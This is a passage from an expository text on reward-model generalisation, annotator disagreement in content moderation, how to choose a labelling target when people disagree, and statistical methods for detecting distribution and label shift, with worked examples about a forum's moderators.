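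Weak labels also account for little of the lost accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, these strong models were on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than strong models trained on the tested dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues calculate that 5.2 of those points would have remained if the strong models had learned from their training dataset's original labels, so using a weaker model's labels accounts for only about 1.2 points.

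### Failure to generalise or a different target

The 5.2 points may not measure a failure to generalise, because the datasets differ in their standards as well as their texts. People chose between two answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated answers on several criteria for UltraFeedback. The preferred answers average 56 tokens (short pieces of text) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

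One result suggests that at least part of the problem is poor generalisation. Training the Llama model on HelpSteer3 labels gave 54.4% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. When the researchers also penalised the model for moving its internal representations far from their original state, accuracy rose to 61.2%. The labels were the same, so a conflict between the two datasets' standards cannot explain the gain. With a Qwen model, however, the penalty lowered accuracy on the same test from 59.4% to 56.8%.

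Lin and colleagues used a cleaner design, in which the same people labelled the training and test data. They trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. A drop in performance therefore cannot come from a difference between two groups of annotators, though the annotators could still judge news differently from Reddit posts.

If the original annotators are available, a developer can ask them to label the new test examples. Suppose a reward model trained on the forum moderators' preferences agrees with a benchmark on 55 of 100 pairs of messages. If the moderators judge the same pairs and agree with the reward model on 90, it has learned their standard well and the benchmark measures a different one. If they agree with the benchmark on 90, the reward model has failed to generalise. If they agree closely with neither, or contradict themselves when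 asked again, the pairs may be too close to support either conclusion.

We can detect some failures without knowing the right answer. If two prompts mean the same thing, no sensible standard would favour a formal answer to one and a casual answer to the other. The inconsistent rankings in RMGAP are therefore evidence of a weakness, although some of the ranking changes may only have swapped two unsuitable answers. Differing standards also do not explain low accuracy on RMGAP well, because the prompt describes what the user wants. Someone who likes casual explanations can still recognise which answer suits a request for a legal definition.

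### Inferring a new group's standard from examples

When the target really differs between groups and the prompt doesn't describe it, a reward model needs other information about the group. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) provide this information as examples in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their model receives several choices made by members of a group, followed by a new pair of options, and predicts which option the group will choose without retraining.

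Their theory represents each option as a list of features and each group's standard as a weight for each feature. They prove that a simple one-layer model given only choices will predict the wrong probabilities for some groups, however many examples it receives. This happens because choice rates level off as preferences get stronger. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the gap between two options from 2 to 4 raises the share of people who choose the better one only from 88% to 98%. The model combines choices in a fixed, linear way, which cannot correct for this flattening in every group.

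The paper concludes that adapting from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. This goes too far, because the proof shows only a limit of the simple model it uses. Under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a group's weights from enough varied choices.

Sun and colleagues add the time people take to choose, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the gap between the options is:

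r_A − r_B = ½ × average choice / average response time

Choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, and time is in the model's own units. When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the average response time falls by more than a third, so response times reveal a difference that is hard to see in the choices.

The researchers tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On simulated groups unlike those in training, adding response times to choices raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from people outside the training data, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%, but with four examples they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

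None of these tests involved comparing a language model's answers. The food experiment also used each person's own ratings of the foods as features, and a developer has no such ratings for messages about removed comments. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably. For text, response times would also depend on the length of the messages, so an annotator who takes a minute may be undecided or just reading.

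## Choosing a target when people disagree about what is right

A reward model can adapt to a group's standard, but someone still has to choose the group. The forum's developer has avoided this choice so far by treating the moderators' verdicts as correct. Members who find the moderators too lenient or too strict about sarcasm may see no reason to accept those verdicts as correct.

### Why data cannot choose the target

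The difficulty can take the form of a short argument:

1. To measure or correct a mismatch, a developer needs a target judgment to compare the labels with.
2. On some moral questions, no target is acceptable to everyone concerned.
3. Data on what people judge do not settle whose judgments should count.
4. On those questions, therefore, statistics alone cannot determine what a correction should aim at.

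The first premise follows from the definition of an error. A model that perfectly reproduces the stricter annotators' labels is 100% accurate against those labels and 92% accurate against the moderators' verdicts. Both figures are correct, and more data would not make either one the model's real accuracy.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose a poll finds that 70% of members want sarcastic comments removed. The poll settles the matter only if majority opinion ought to decide it, which is a separate question. A second poll on whether majorities should decide would raise the same question again.

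Many moral cases are uncontested. Nearly everyone would remove a death threat, so the developer can measure errors on threats without settling the dispute about sarcasm. The argument therefore applies only to contested cases, but those may be numerous. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Even unanimous posts may be contested. If 80% of people would choose one label and 20% another, three randomly chosen annotators would still all agree 52% of the time.

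The amount of disagreement also depends on the question. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) used human answers to five questions about 300 TikTok posts. Agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political but 0.48 on whether it was intolerant, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Another reply is that a fair procedure can settle the target. Members could elect a panel and accept its decisions even when they disagree, as people accept election results. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that juries of a platform's own members can make contested decisions seem more legitimate. But someone has to decide who may vote, whether banned members count and how large a majority is enough. People may find it easier to agree on these points than on sarcasm, and if they do, the developer has a target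 based on their agreement rather than on a statistical calculation.

The last reply is that some moral judgments are correct whatever people think. Majorities once accepted slavery, and they were wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defends a related view in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), that people's uncertainty about morality does not change how they should act. If there are moral truths, disagreement does not make all targets equally good, and a developer can reject some, such as a standard that permits slurs against one religion only. But a correct answer helps with measurement only if someone can identify it. No test comparable to a biopsy can show whether a remark was disrespectful, so people who believe in moral truth still have to argue for their target on moral grounds.

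### Telling disagreement from error

The argument covers only contested cases, so the developer needs to know which disagreements are real. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates disagreements over questions with several valid answers from those that arise because an annotator misread the guidelines or stopped paying attention.

Besides errors due to the item, the annotator and the occasion, the model by Chew and colleagues allows for true values that differ between people:

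μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared reading of item j, and δ_ij is the lasting difference in how annotator i reads it. Suppose two annotators both leave up a sarcastic comment. One believes sarcasm is disrespectful but tends to miss it, which is a stable tendency to err. The other recognises the sarcasm and thinks it acceptable, which is a difference in δ. Their labels are identical, so the developer can tell them apart only by asking them another question.

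Chew and colleagues propose a check in which annotators judge one another's answers. They applied it to existing data on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained why. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The analysis divides the variation in their judgments among four sources:

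log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

If most of the variation comes from the items, some sentences are hard for everyone and a single shared truth is plausible. If most of it comes from the people and the pairings, certain people consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject that of others, which makes several individual truths more plausible.

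Judges account for 49% of the variation among these sources, items for 40%, pairs for 10% and labellers for 1%. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, though they call the pattern evidence, not proof. The evidence is fairly weak. The large share for judges shows that some people accept explanations more readily than others, which could happen even if every item had one right answer. The variation from pairs is the clearest sign of different standards, but it is small, and 4 of the 16 pairs are people judging their own answers. There were also only four annotators, and the task was not a moral one.

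In the same data, annotators had about nine times the usual odds of disagreeing with the consensus label on ambiguous items, but lower odds of later rejecting their own answer (odds ratio 0.68). The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. The second suggests that people who give an unpopular answer to an ambiguous question often stand by it.

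The forum's developer could ask the annotators to review their verdicts on sarcasm after reading the moderators' reasons. If the annotators withdraw their verdicts, the original labels were mistakes by their own standard. If they keep their verdicts, the developer has to choose a target.

### Candidate targets

One possible target is the verdicts of the people who already make the decisions. Kim and colleagues in effect adopted this target when they trained models on Reddit moderators' removals. Moderators already have the authority to decide, and the developer can record what they do. The best objection is that their verdicts may not reflect a common standard. For *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025), five experts with experience of moderation or of research on it, and a larger group of crowdworkers, judged whether 225 comments needed a moderator to step in. Agreement among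 the experts was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.055). The experts flagged fewer than 30% of comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. Annotators also disagreed about a sarcastic apology for not being up to someone's standards, which 75% of them thought needed moderation.

Moderators of a single forum would probably agree more than the five experts did. The experts came from different communities, and "moderation" in this study included keeping a discussion on topic and helping people improve their comments, as well as enforcing rules.

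**Verdicts under improved conditions.** Moderators are sometimes tired or in a hurry, so the target could be the verdict they would reach with enough time and information. The forum's target is a mild version, since it assumes the moderators read each comment carefully. The essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes the extreme version, in which people defer to the values they would hold if they were "perfectly wise and informed". This target explains why a moderator's slip counts as an error. However, nobody can observe such verdicts, and two wise and informed people might still disagree. A developer can give the moderators the whole thread and a second look, but the resulting verdicts are a proxy for the ideal ones.

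One possible target is a written policy set by an accountable body. Annotators apply the policy's guidelines instead of their own opinions, which Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive labelling. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends this approach for content moderation. People can read the policy, criticise it and hold the body that wrote it responsible. The main objection is that no policy anticipates every case. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses the familiar example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which would keep out an ambulance. Someone has to interpret the rule, which brings back the disagreement.

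**The distribution of views.** Some researchers treat disagreement as information worth keeping, which is called perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which may weight annotators unequally but still produces one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps the full distribution of answers. A model trained to predict that distribution might estimate that 40% of members see a violation.

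Whether models are scored against the majority answer or the distribution of answers can change which one looks best. Ruiz and colleagues compared three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 VL model. The middle one came closest to the distribution of human answers about intolerance, but it had the lowest F1 against the majority's answers about politics (0.83, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the others). These scores cover different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the target. The best objection to using a distribution as the target is that a forum has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues add that people making these decisions need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many.

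**The views of those affected.** Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement about the group is harmful, because they bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. The researchers built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Adding annotators' demographic details and survey answers lowered the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a 0-to-4 scale.

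One objection is that the person who wrote a comment is affected too and may lose an account over it. Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other, so someone has to decide who speaks for them. Collecting their views also exposes them to repeated abuse. Muhumuza and colleagues favor recruiting annotators from targeted groups, but only if they volunteer and receive fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

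### How the counting rule decides

Even after choosing whose views count, the developer has to combine them. Suppose a comment targets a group that makes up a fifth of the forum's users. In that group 80% see a violation, as do 30% of everyone else. The overall share is:

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40

Different rules for combining these views give different verdicts:

| Rule | Share who see a violation | Verdict |
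|---|---|---|
| Majority of all users | 40% | The comment stays |
| Majority of the targeted group | 80% | The moderators remove it |
| Equal weight for the group and for everyone else | 55% | The moderators remove it |
| Report the distribution | 40% | None until someone sets a cut-off |

If the targeted group has weight w, the weighted share exceeds one half when 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5, or w > 0.4. The comment therefore comes down only if the group's weight is more than twice its share of the users. Opinions are the same in every row of the table, so what happens to the comment depends only on the rule.

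Hiring more annotators would not help the targeted group. The majority label is "violation" 35% of the time with three randomly chosen users and 27% with nine, and it approaches zero as the number grows. If the group supplies only a twentieth of the annotators, the expected share of votes for a violation falls to 32.5%. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of mostly younger crowdworkers.

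### Keeping disagreement in the training labels

A developer could postpone choosing a target by training on everyone's answers. Muhumuza and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of BERT on HateXplain. The first learned from majority labels, also called hard labels. The second learned from soft labels, which record each answer's share of the votes, so two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" become 67% and 33%. The third used a method from *Dealing with Disagreements*, with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and averaged the outputs to reach a verdict.

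| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, all contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, contested posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hateful/offensive split | 71% | 65% | 50% |

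None of the methods did well at distinguishing hateful posts from offensive ones. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy, and separate outputs reduced it, though they also made the model less confident in its mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when people label the posts. Among other changes, they suggest replacing the two categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. A scale would record people's views in more detail, but the forum would still have to choose the score at which it removes a comment.

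The study seems to measure accuracy against the majority label even on contested posts, so a model that learned the minority's view would be marked wrong. When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so accuracy just under 60% is less bad than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs also merges the views that the method was supposed to keep apart. They also found that predictions on contested posts matched a minority annotator about 30% of the time for all three models, so separate outputs did little to represent minorities.

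The annotators seem to have disagreed about where hate begins. They had highlighted the words behind their labels, and in 58% of the pairs where one person chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", both had highlighted more than half of the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, although even a careless reader would notice an obvious slur. Annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive" on 405 of the 950 contested test posts. On the rest, at least one annotator chose "normal", and these disagreements matter more to a forum that removes both hateful and offensive comments.

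Giving a model a separate output for each annotator looks better when the target is each annotator's own label. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, scored models against this target on a different hate-speech dataset. A model with separate outputs had an F1 of 0.608, compared with 0.415 for one trained on majority labels. Their own method, which learns from combinations of annotators' characteristics such as age, education and politics, reached 0.725. They explain that separate outputs need plenty of labels from each person, while many of the more than 2,000 annotators had supplied only about 20. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier work on moral content, where sparse labels made predictions for individual annotators unstable. The results of comparing training methods therefore depend on both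 the target and the number of labels from each annotator.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to make the operator of a model state whose judgments count. They used 107,620 social media comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. Five annotators had rated each comment, out of a pool of 17,280. The method has three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's demographic groups and that person's past ratings.
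2. The operator fills a jury of, for example, 12 seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings.
3. The system repeats the draw 100 times and returns the median jury's rating.

The operator can give some seats to different groups depending on a comment's topic. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. In the example of the targeted fifth, increasing the group's seats from two to five would reverse the verdict, because those three seats raise the average number of votes for a violation from 4.6 to 6.1.

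The model's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. The improvement was larger for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so group membership alone was a poor guide to a person's ratings.

The researchers also recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, the share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's annotators. The juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. Some of these reversals probably came from using a different model rather than from the composition of the jury. Whether a reversal is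 an improvement depends on the target.

Fleisig and colleagues object that an operator may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may pick jurors who share the operator's views. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They claim only that the process can be fair, not that its outcomes will be, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors also never read or discuss the comment, because the system only predicts their ratings.

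These objections also apply to majority vote, where the jury is whoever labelled the data. In this dataset that jury was 74% white, and nobody had to justify its makeup.

### Weights that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil consider systems that combine several ethical theories and give each a weight, or credence, that represents the share of people who favour it. Researchers usually collect these preferences with simplified scenarios, but the right weights may be different when a machine has to act. In a real emergency, a robot may have too little time to predict consequences reliably, and Szabo and Modgil argue that theories which depend on those predictions should then count for less.

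In one example, a firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a hospital under blockade. The left room contains insulin that many patients may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot judges each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a rule, such as saving a life in danger, when one applies, and otherwise calculates consequences.

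| Theory | Original weight | Score, left room | Adjusted weight, left | Score, right room | Adjusted weight, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |

Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever it relies on a rushed prediction, and then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions, so rescaling restores the original weights. For the right room, only two-level utilitarianism has a rule to follow, and it gains most of the weight. The totals are:

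left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot chooses the room on the right, although both theories prefer the one on the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of methods. They regard the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern found within groups reverses in the total. At Berkeley, for instance, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, mainly because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

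The comparison is only partly convincing. Women and men applied to different departments, whereas the robot's weights differ between the rooms because the method adjusts them separately. With any single set of weights, the left room scores exactly one point higher. Rescaling also hides the problem that motivated the adjustment, since the left room keeps its full score of 2.2 even though both theories' predictions about it are unreliable.

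A simpler method would keep the original weights and multiply the unreliable scores by 0.1. The left room would then get 0.22 and the right room 1.2, so the robot would make the same choice. But the right room would now score higher under two-level utilitarianism, by 3 to 0.4, so the robot would not be overriding a unanimous preference. This method assumes that a score of zero is neutral and, like the original method, that scores from different theories are on a common scale. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their moral views by either of the two formulas they propose, or that machines should.

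## Detecting a mismatch between labels and deployment

Suppose the forum has settled on its moderators' verdicts as the target. The developer now needs to find out whether a model trained on other people's labels departs from those verdicts in use, and by how much. The available methods differ in the data they need and the shifts they can detect:

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
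| Reading the annotators' instructions | The dataset's documentation | A question that differs from the target judgment |
| Two-sample test | Inputs from training and deployment | A change in the inputs, harmful or not |
| Confidence-based estimate | Deployment inputs and the model's probabilities | A loss of accuracy on inputs that make the model less certain |
| Audit set | A few hundred deployment cases with new labels | Any difference between the model's verdicts and the target |
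| Performance decomposition | Labelled cases from training and deployment | How much of a loss comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels |
| Discriminant validity test | Labels for the intended outcome and for one the model should not track | A score that follows the wrong outcome |
| Drift monitor | Regular batches of new data, some with labels | Changes since a reference batch |

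### Reading the instructions

The easiest check is to compare the annotators' instructions with the forum's rule. If the rule bans insults but the annotators were instructed to mark any comment that might drive a reader away, the developer has found a concept shift before training a model.

The experiments by Balagopalan, Kern and Moon and their colleagues show that labels can also depend on whether annotators saw the rule, how the screen was laid out and how much of the conversation they read. A dataset's documentation should therefore reproduce the question word for word, with its definitions, examples and layout, and state whether annotators knew what would follow from their answers. It should also describe who the annotators were, when they worked, how much of each conversation they saw and how the developer combined their answers. Releasing each person's answers separately lets later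 users combine them differently. If a language model supplied the labels, users need the model's exact version and the full prompt, since Reiter and colleagues found that both the model and the task design can change the labels considerably.

Reading the instructions can reveal that annotators were asked the wrong question, but not how many labels this affected. Good instructions don't guarantee good labels, since annotators may skim them or apply their own idea of disrespect.

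### Comparing the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions on images. For the forum, the procedure would be:

1. Take 1,000 comments like those in the training data and 1,000 from the live forum.
2. Reduce each comment to a few numbers, because tests work poorly on data with thousands of dimensions. In the image experiments, the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data worked best for this.
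3. For each number, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If 70% of the training comments but only 58% of the live ones have a predicted violation probability below 0.2, the gap is at least 12 percentage points. With samples of this size, a gap above about 6 points is significant at the 5% level.
4. When testing several numbers, divide the 5% by how many there are, so that extra tests do not produce extra false alarms.

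Alternatively, the developer can train a second classifier to tell training comments from live ones and test it on comments it has not seen. If it does significantly better than 50%, the inputs have changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the comments that this classifier most confidently identifies as live and checking the original model on them. This gives a quick indication of whether the shift is harmful, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual comments.

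These tests can miss harmful changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the 2018 study with 1,000 examples per test. When both the images and the class frequencies changed, all three tests detected every shift in handwritten digits and about 60% of shifts in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But on CIFAR-10, two of the tests detected none of the 15 adversarial shifts, which alter images slightly to fool a classifier, and the third detected about one.

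Shift detectors also raise alarms about changes that do little harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined four tabular datasets, including bank marketing and credit default, in which accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points. Five standard detectors separated the old data from the new with an AUC of at least 0.9. The paper's own method, which is meant to find harmful shifts, also raised an alarm on each dataset with at least one of the two models tested.

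### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability with each verdict. If these probabilities are calibrated, the model is right on, for example, 80% of the comments to which it assigns 80% confidence. Developers can then use its average confidence on live comments to estimate its accuracy on them without any new labels. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities using labelled data from the training distribution.

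Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. Suppose the model is right on 94% of held-out comments. They set the threshold at the confidence that 94% of all held-out comments reach, say 0.7. If only 88% of live comments reach 0.7, the method estimates an accuracy of 88% on live comments. On a range of image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

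Adjusting confidence the same way for all classes can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model is right about 98% of the comments it keeps and 80% of those it removes, and it removes 20% of comments. Its accuracy is 94.4%, and the adjustment could match that figure by giving both groups an average confidence of 94.4%. If the model later removes half of all comments and is still as accurate within each group, its overall accuracy falls to 89%, but the accuracy estimated from its confidence stays at 94.4%.

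Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this by calibrating each class separately, and they also combine several measures of confidence. They report 43% less estimation error than the best existing methods on real-world classification tasks. They focus mainly on changes in how data are acquired, such as different scanner settings at a hospital. These settings do not change which patients are ill, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works when the correct label changes.

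### When only the verdicts change

Suppose the forum receives the same mix of comments as before, and 800 of every 10,000 are borderline. The model agrees with the moderators on 95% of the borderline comments and 95% of the rest, and its average confidence is also 95%. The moderators then reverse their verdict on every borderline comment. The model had been right on 760 of these and is now right on only 40, so its overall accuracy falls to 87.8%.

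Neither method would detect this. The comments have the same distribution as before, so there is no difference for a two-sample test to detect. The model gives the same probabilities as before, so the confidence-based estimate remains 95%. Forums A and B posed the same problem because their unlabelled data were identical.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the problem on about 590,000 online transactions. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then used three kinds of label-free monitor to track the transactions, the model's scores and its uncertainty for five more periods. In one scenario, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until recorded fraud in the last period was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. The relabelling did not change any monitor's readings.

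That result was certain in advance because the monitors never used the labels, but it shows how misleading a dashboard can be. The monitors' combined score for the last period was 0.294 with or without the relabelling, while a score calculated with the labels fell from 0.167 to 0.008. When Solozobov changed the transactions instead, the monitors detected the change in every period. Solozobov concludes that operators need periodic checks against true labels, which in fraud detection may arrive only days or months later.

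Stronger assumptions can make some label changes detectable. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the label and a few input features shift together, and that the remaining features keep the same distribution for any given combination of the label and those few features. For example, violations might become more common in the forum's gaming section and rarer elsewhere, while violations in each section look the same as before. If the remaining features differ enough between violations and acceptable comments, the new mix of comments reveals the new violation rates. On real datasets, this method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66%. It would not help if the moderators started accepting sarcasm, because violations would then look different.

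### Relabelling a sample of live cases

An audit set can reveal changed verdicts because it contains new labels from the people whose judgment the developer has chosen as the target. Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 posts. The developer draws 400 posts at random and has people judge them without seeing the model's verdicts. On 14% of the 400, the model flagged a post that people cleared, and on 2% it missed a post that people flagged. The estimated share of posts that really break the rule is:

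30% − 14% + 2% = 18%

To find the margin of error, score each relabelled post −1 if the model flagged it wrongly, +1 if the model missed it, and 0 if the model and people agree. The average score is −0.12, which is the correction to the model's 30%. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456

The standard error is √(0.1456 / 400) = 0.019, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore about 18%, give or take 4 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

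In the same sample, the model is right on 84% of posts, but almost half of its flags (14 of every 30) are mistaken. The model's verdicts barely improve the estimate of the violation rate, since the 400 human verdicts alone would give a margin of error of 3.8 points. They would help more if the model agreed with people more often.

A random sample contains few contentious posts, where changed verdicts are most likely. The developer can deliberately include more of them, provided that each one then counts for less. Contentious posts might be those on which the original annotators disagreed, those with a predicted probability near the cut-off, or those on a disputed subject such as sarcasm. The definition has to be fixed before sampling. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 posts are contentious:

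| | Contentious posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Relabelled | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Missed | 12 | 2 |
| Number of posts each relabelled post represents | 10 | 40 |

Ignoring the weights would give 27.5% wrongly flagged and 3.5% missed, and so a true rate of only 6%. With the weights, the shares are:

wrongly flagged: (100 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 10,000 = 14%

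missed: (12 × 10 + 2 × 40) / 10,000 = 2%

The estimate is again 18%, but the margin falls from 3.7 points to 3.2, and the number of labels on contentious posts rises from about 80 to 200. The sample still needs the other posts, because a model can be confidently wrong about cases that nobody expected to be contentious.

Audit labels can also reveal where a model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict when the old one is right. In one of its examples, the old model becomes unreliable only when a single feature is below a certain value. The second model only has to learn that cut-off, which may be easier than relearning the whole task. On the forum, the second model might learn that the old one is reliable except on sarcastic comments.

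### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

An audit measures the loss but does not explain it. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, which WhyShift used to attribute losses to concept shift, compares labels on inputs that are common in both training and deployment. If p(x) and q(x) are an input's probabilities in training and deployment, its weight in this shared distribution is proportional to:

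p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A kind of comment that makes up 4% of both the training set and the live comments gets about 20 times the weight of one that makes up 4% of the training set but only 0.1% of the live comments. Developers usually don't know these shares, so they train a classifier to predict which set a comment came from. The comments whose source is hardest to predict get the most weight.

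The method then calculates the model's error at four points, changing one thing at a time:

1. training inputs with training labels
2. shared inputs with training labels
3. shared inputs with deployment labels
4. deployment inputs with deployment labels

The increase in error from the first point to the second comes from a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs. The increase from the second to the third comes from changed labels, since the inputs are the same at both points. The increase from the third to the fourth comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training. The three increases sum to the total rise in error.

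In the paper's main example, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained a model to predict employment from census data for West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Changed labels accounted for 6.29 points of the fall, with a standard error of about one point. The table also shows three other cases from the paper, two of them on recognising land use in satellite images:

| Training → deployment | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed labels | Rare or new inputs |
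|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 → general population | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Older → newer satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Older → newer satellite images, training that makes the two sets look alike | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The researchers had created the Maryland shift by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people with the same recorded characteristics were employed at different rates in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

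Nobody in this example applied a new standard, so the "changed labels" part can come from missing context as well as from a change in judgment. On the forum, the developer could add the type of conversation to the inputs and check whether this part shrinks.

In the satellite example, making the two sets look alike reduced the loss from changed inputs but created a loss of similar size from changed labels. Zhao and colleagues had constructed the same failure with numbers on a line, and here it occurred with real images.

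The decomposition works only where the two sets of inputs overlap, and it applies to average error but not directly to F1. It also describes the whole population, so it may hide a large change in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework for detecting uneven performance losses across groups and testing whether changes in inputs or in outcomes explain them.

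### Testing what a proxy label tracks

When the label is a proxy, the developer may have no direct measure of the intended outcome to audit against. Coston's test is a partial check that compares how well a score predicts acceptable proxies for the intended outcome with how well it predicts something it should not. For a forum model trained on members' reports, the developer could use moderators' past removals as the acceptable proxy and unpopular political opinions as what the score should not predict.

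The developer first uses held-out data to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome, so that it gives the best available estimate of the probability of, for example, a removal or an unpopular opinion. The developer then calculates the prediction error for every case and outcome, and tests whether errors are larger for the outcome the model should not track. The model passes if they are significantly larger. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be tracking the wrong thing or the sample may be too small.

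Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when these three were compared with gender, which was the hardest of the four outcomes to predict for 45.7% of students and the easiest for 2.4%. It did not pass when they were compared with race, which was the easiest to predict for 91%. A version trained to hide race also did not pass.

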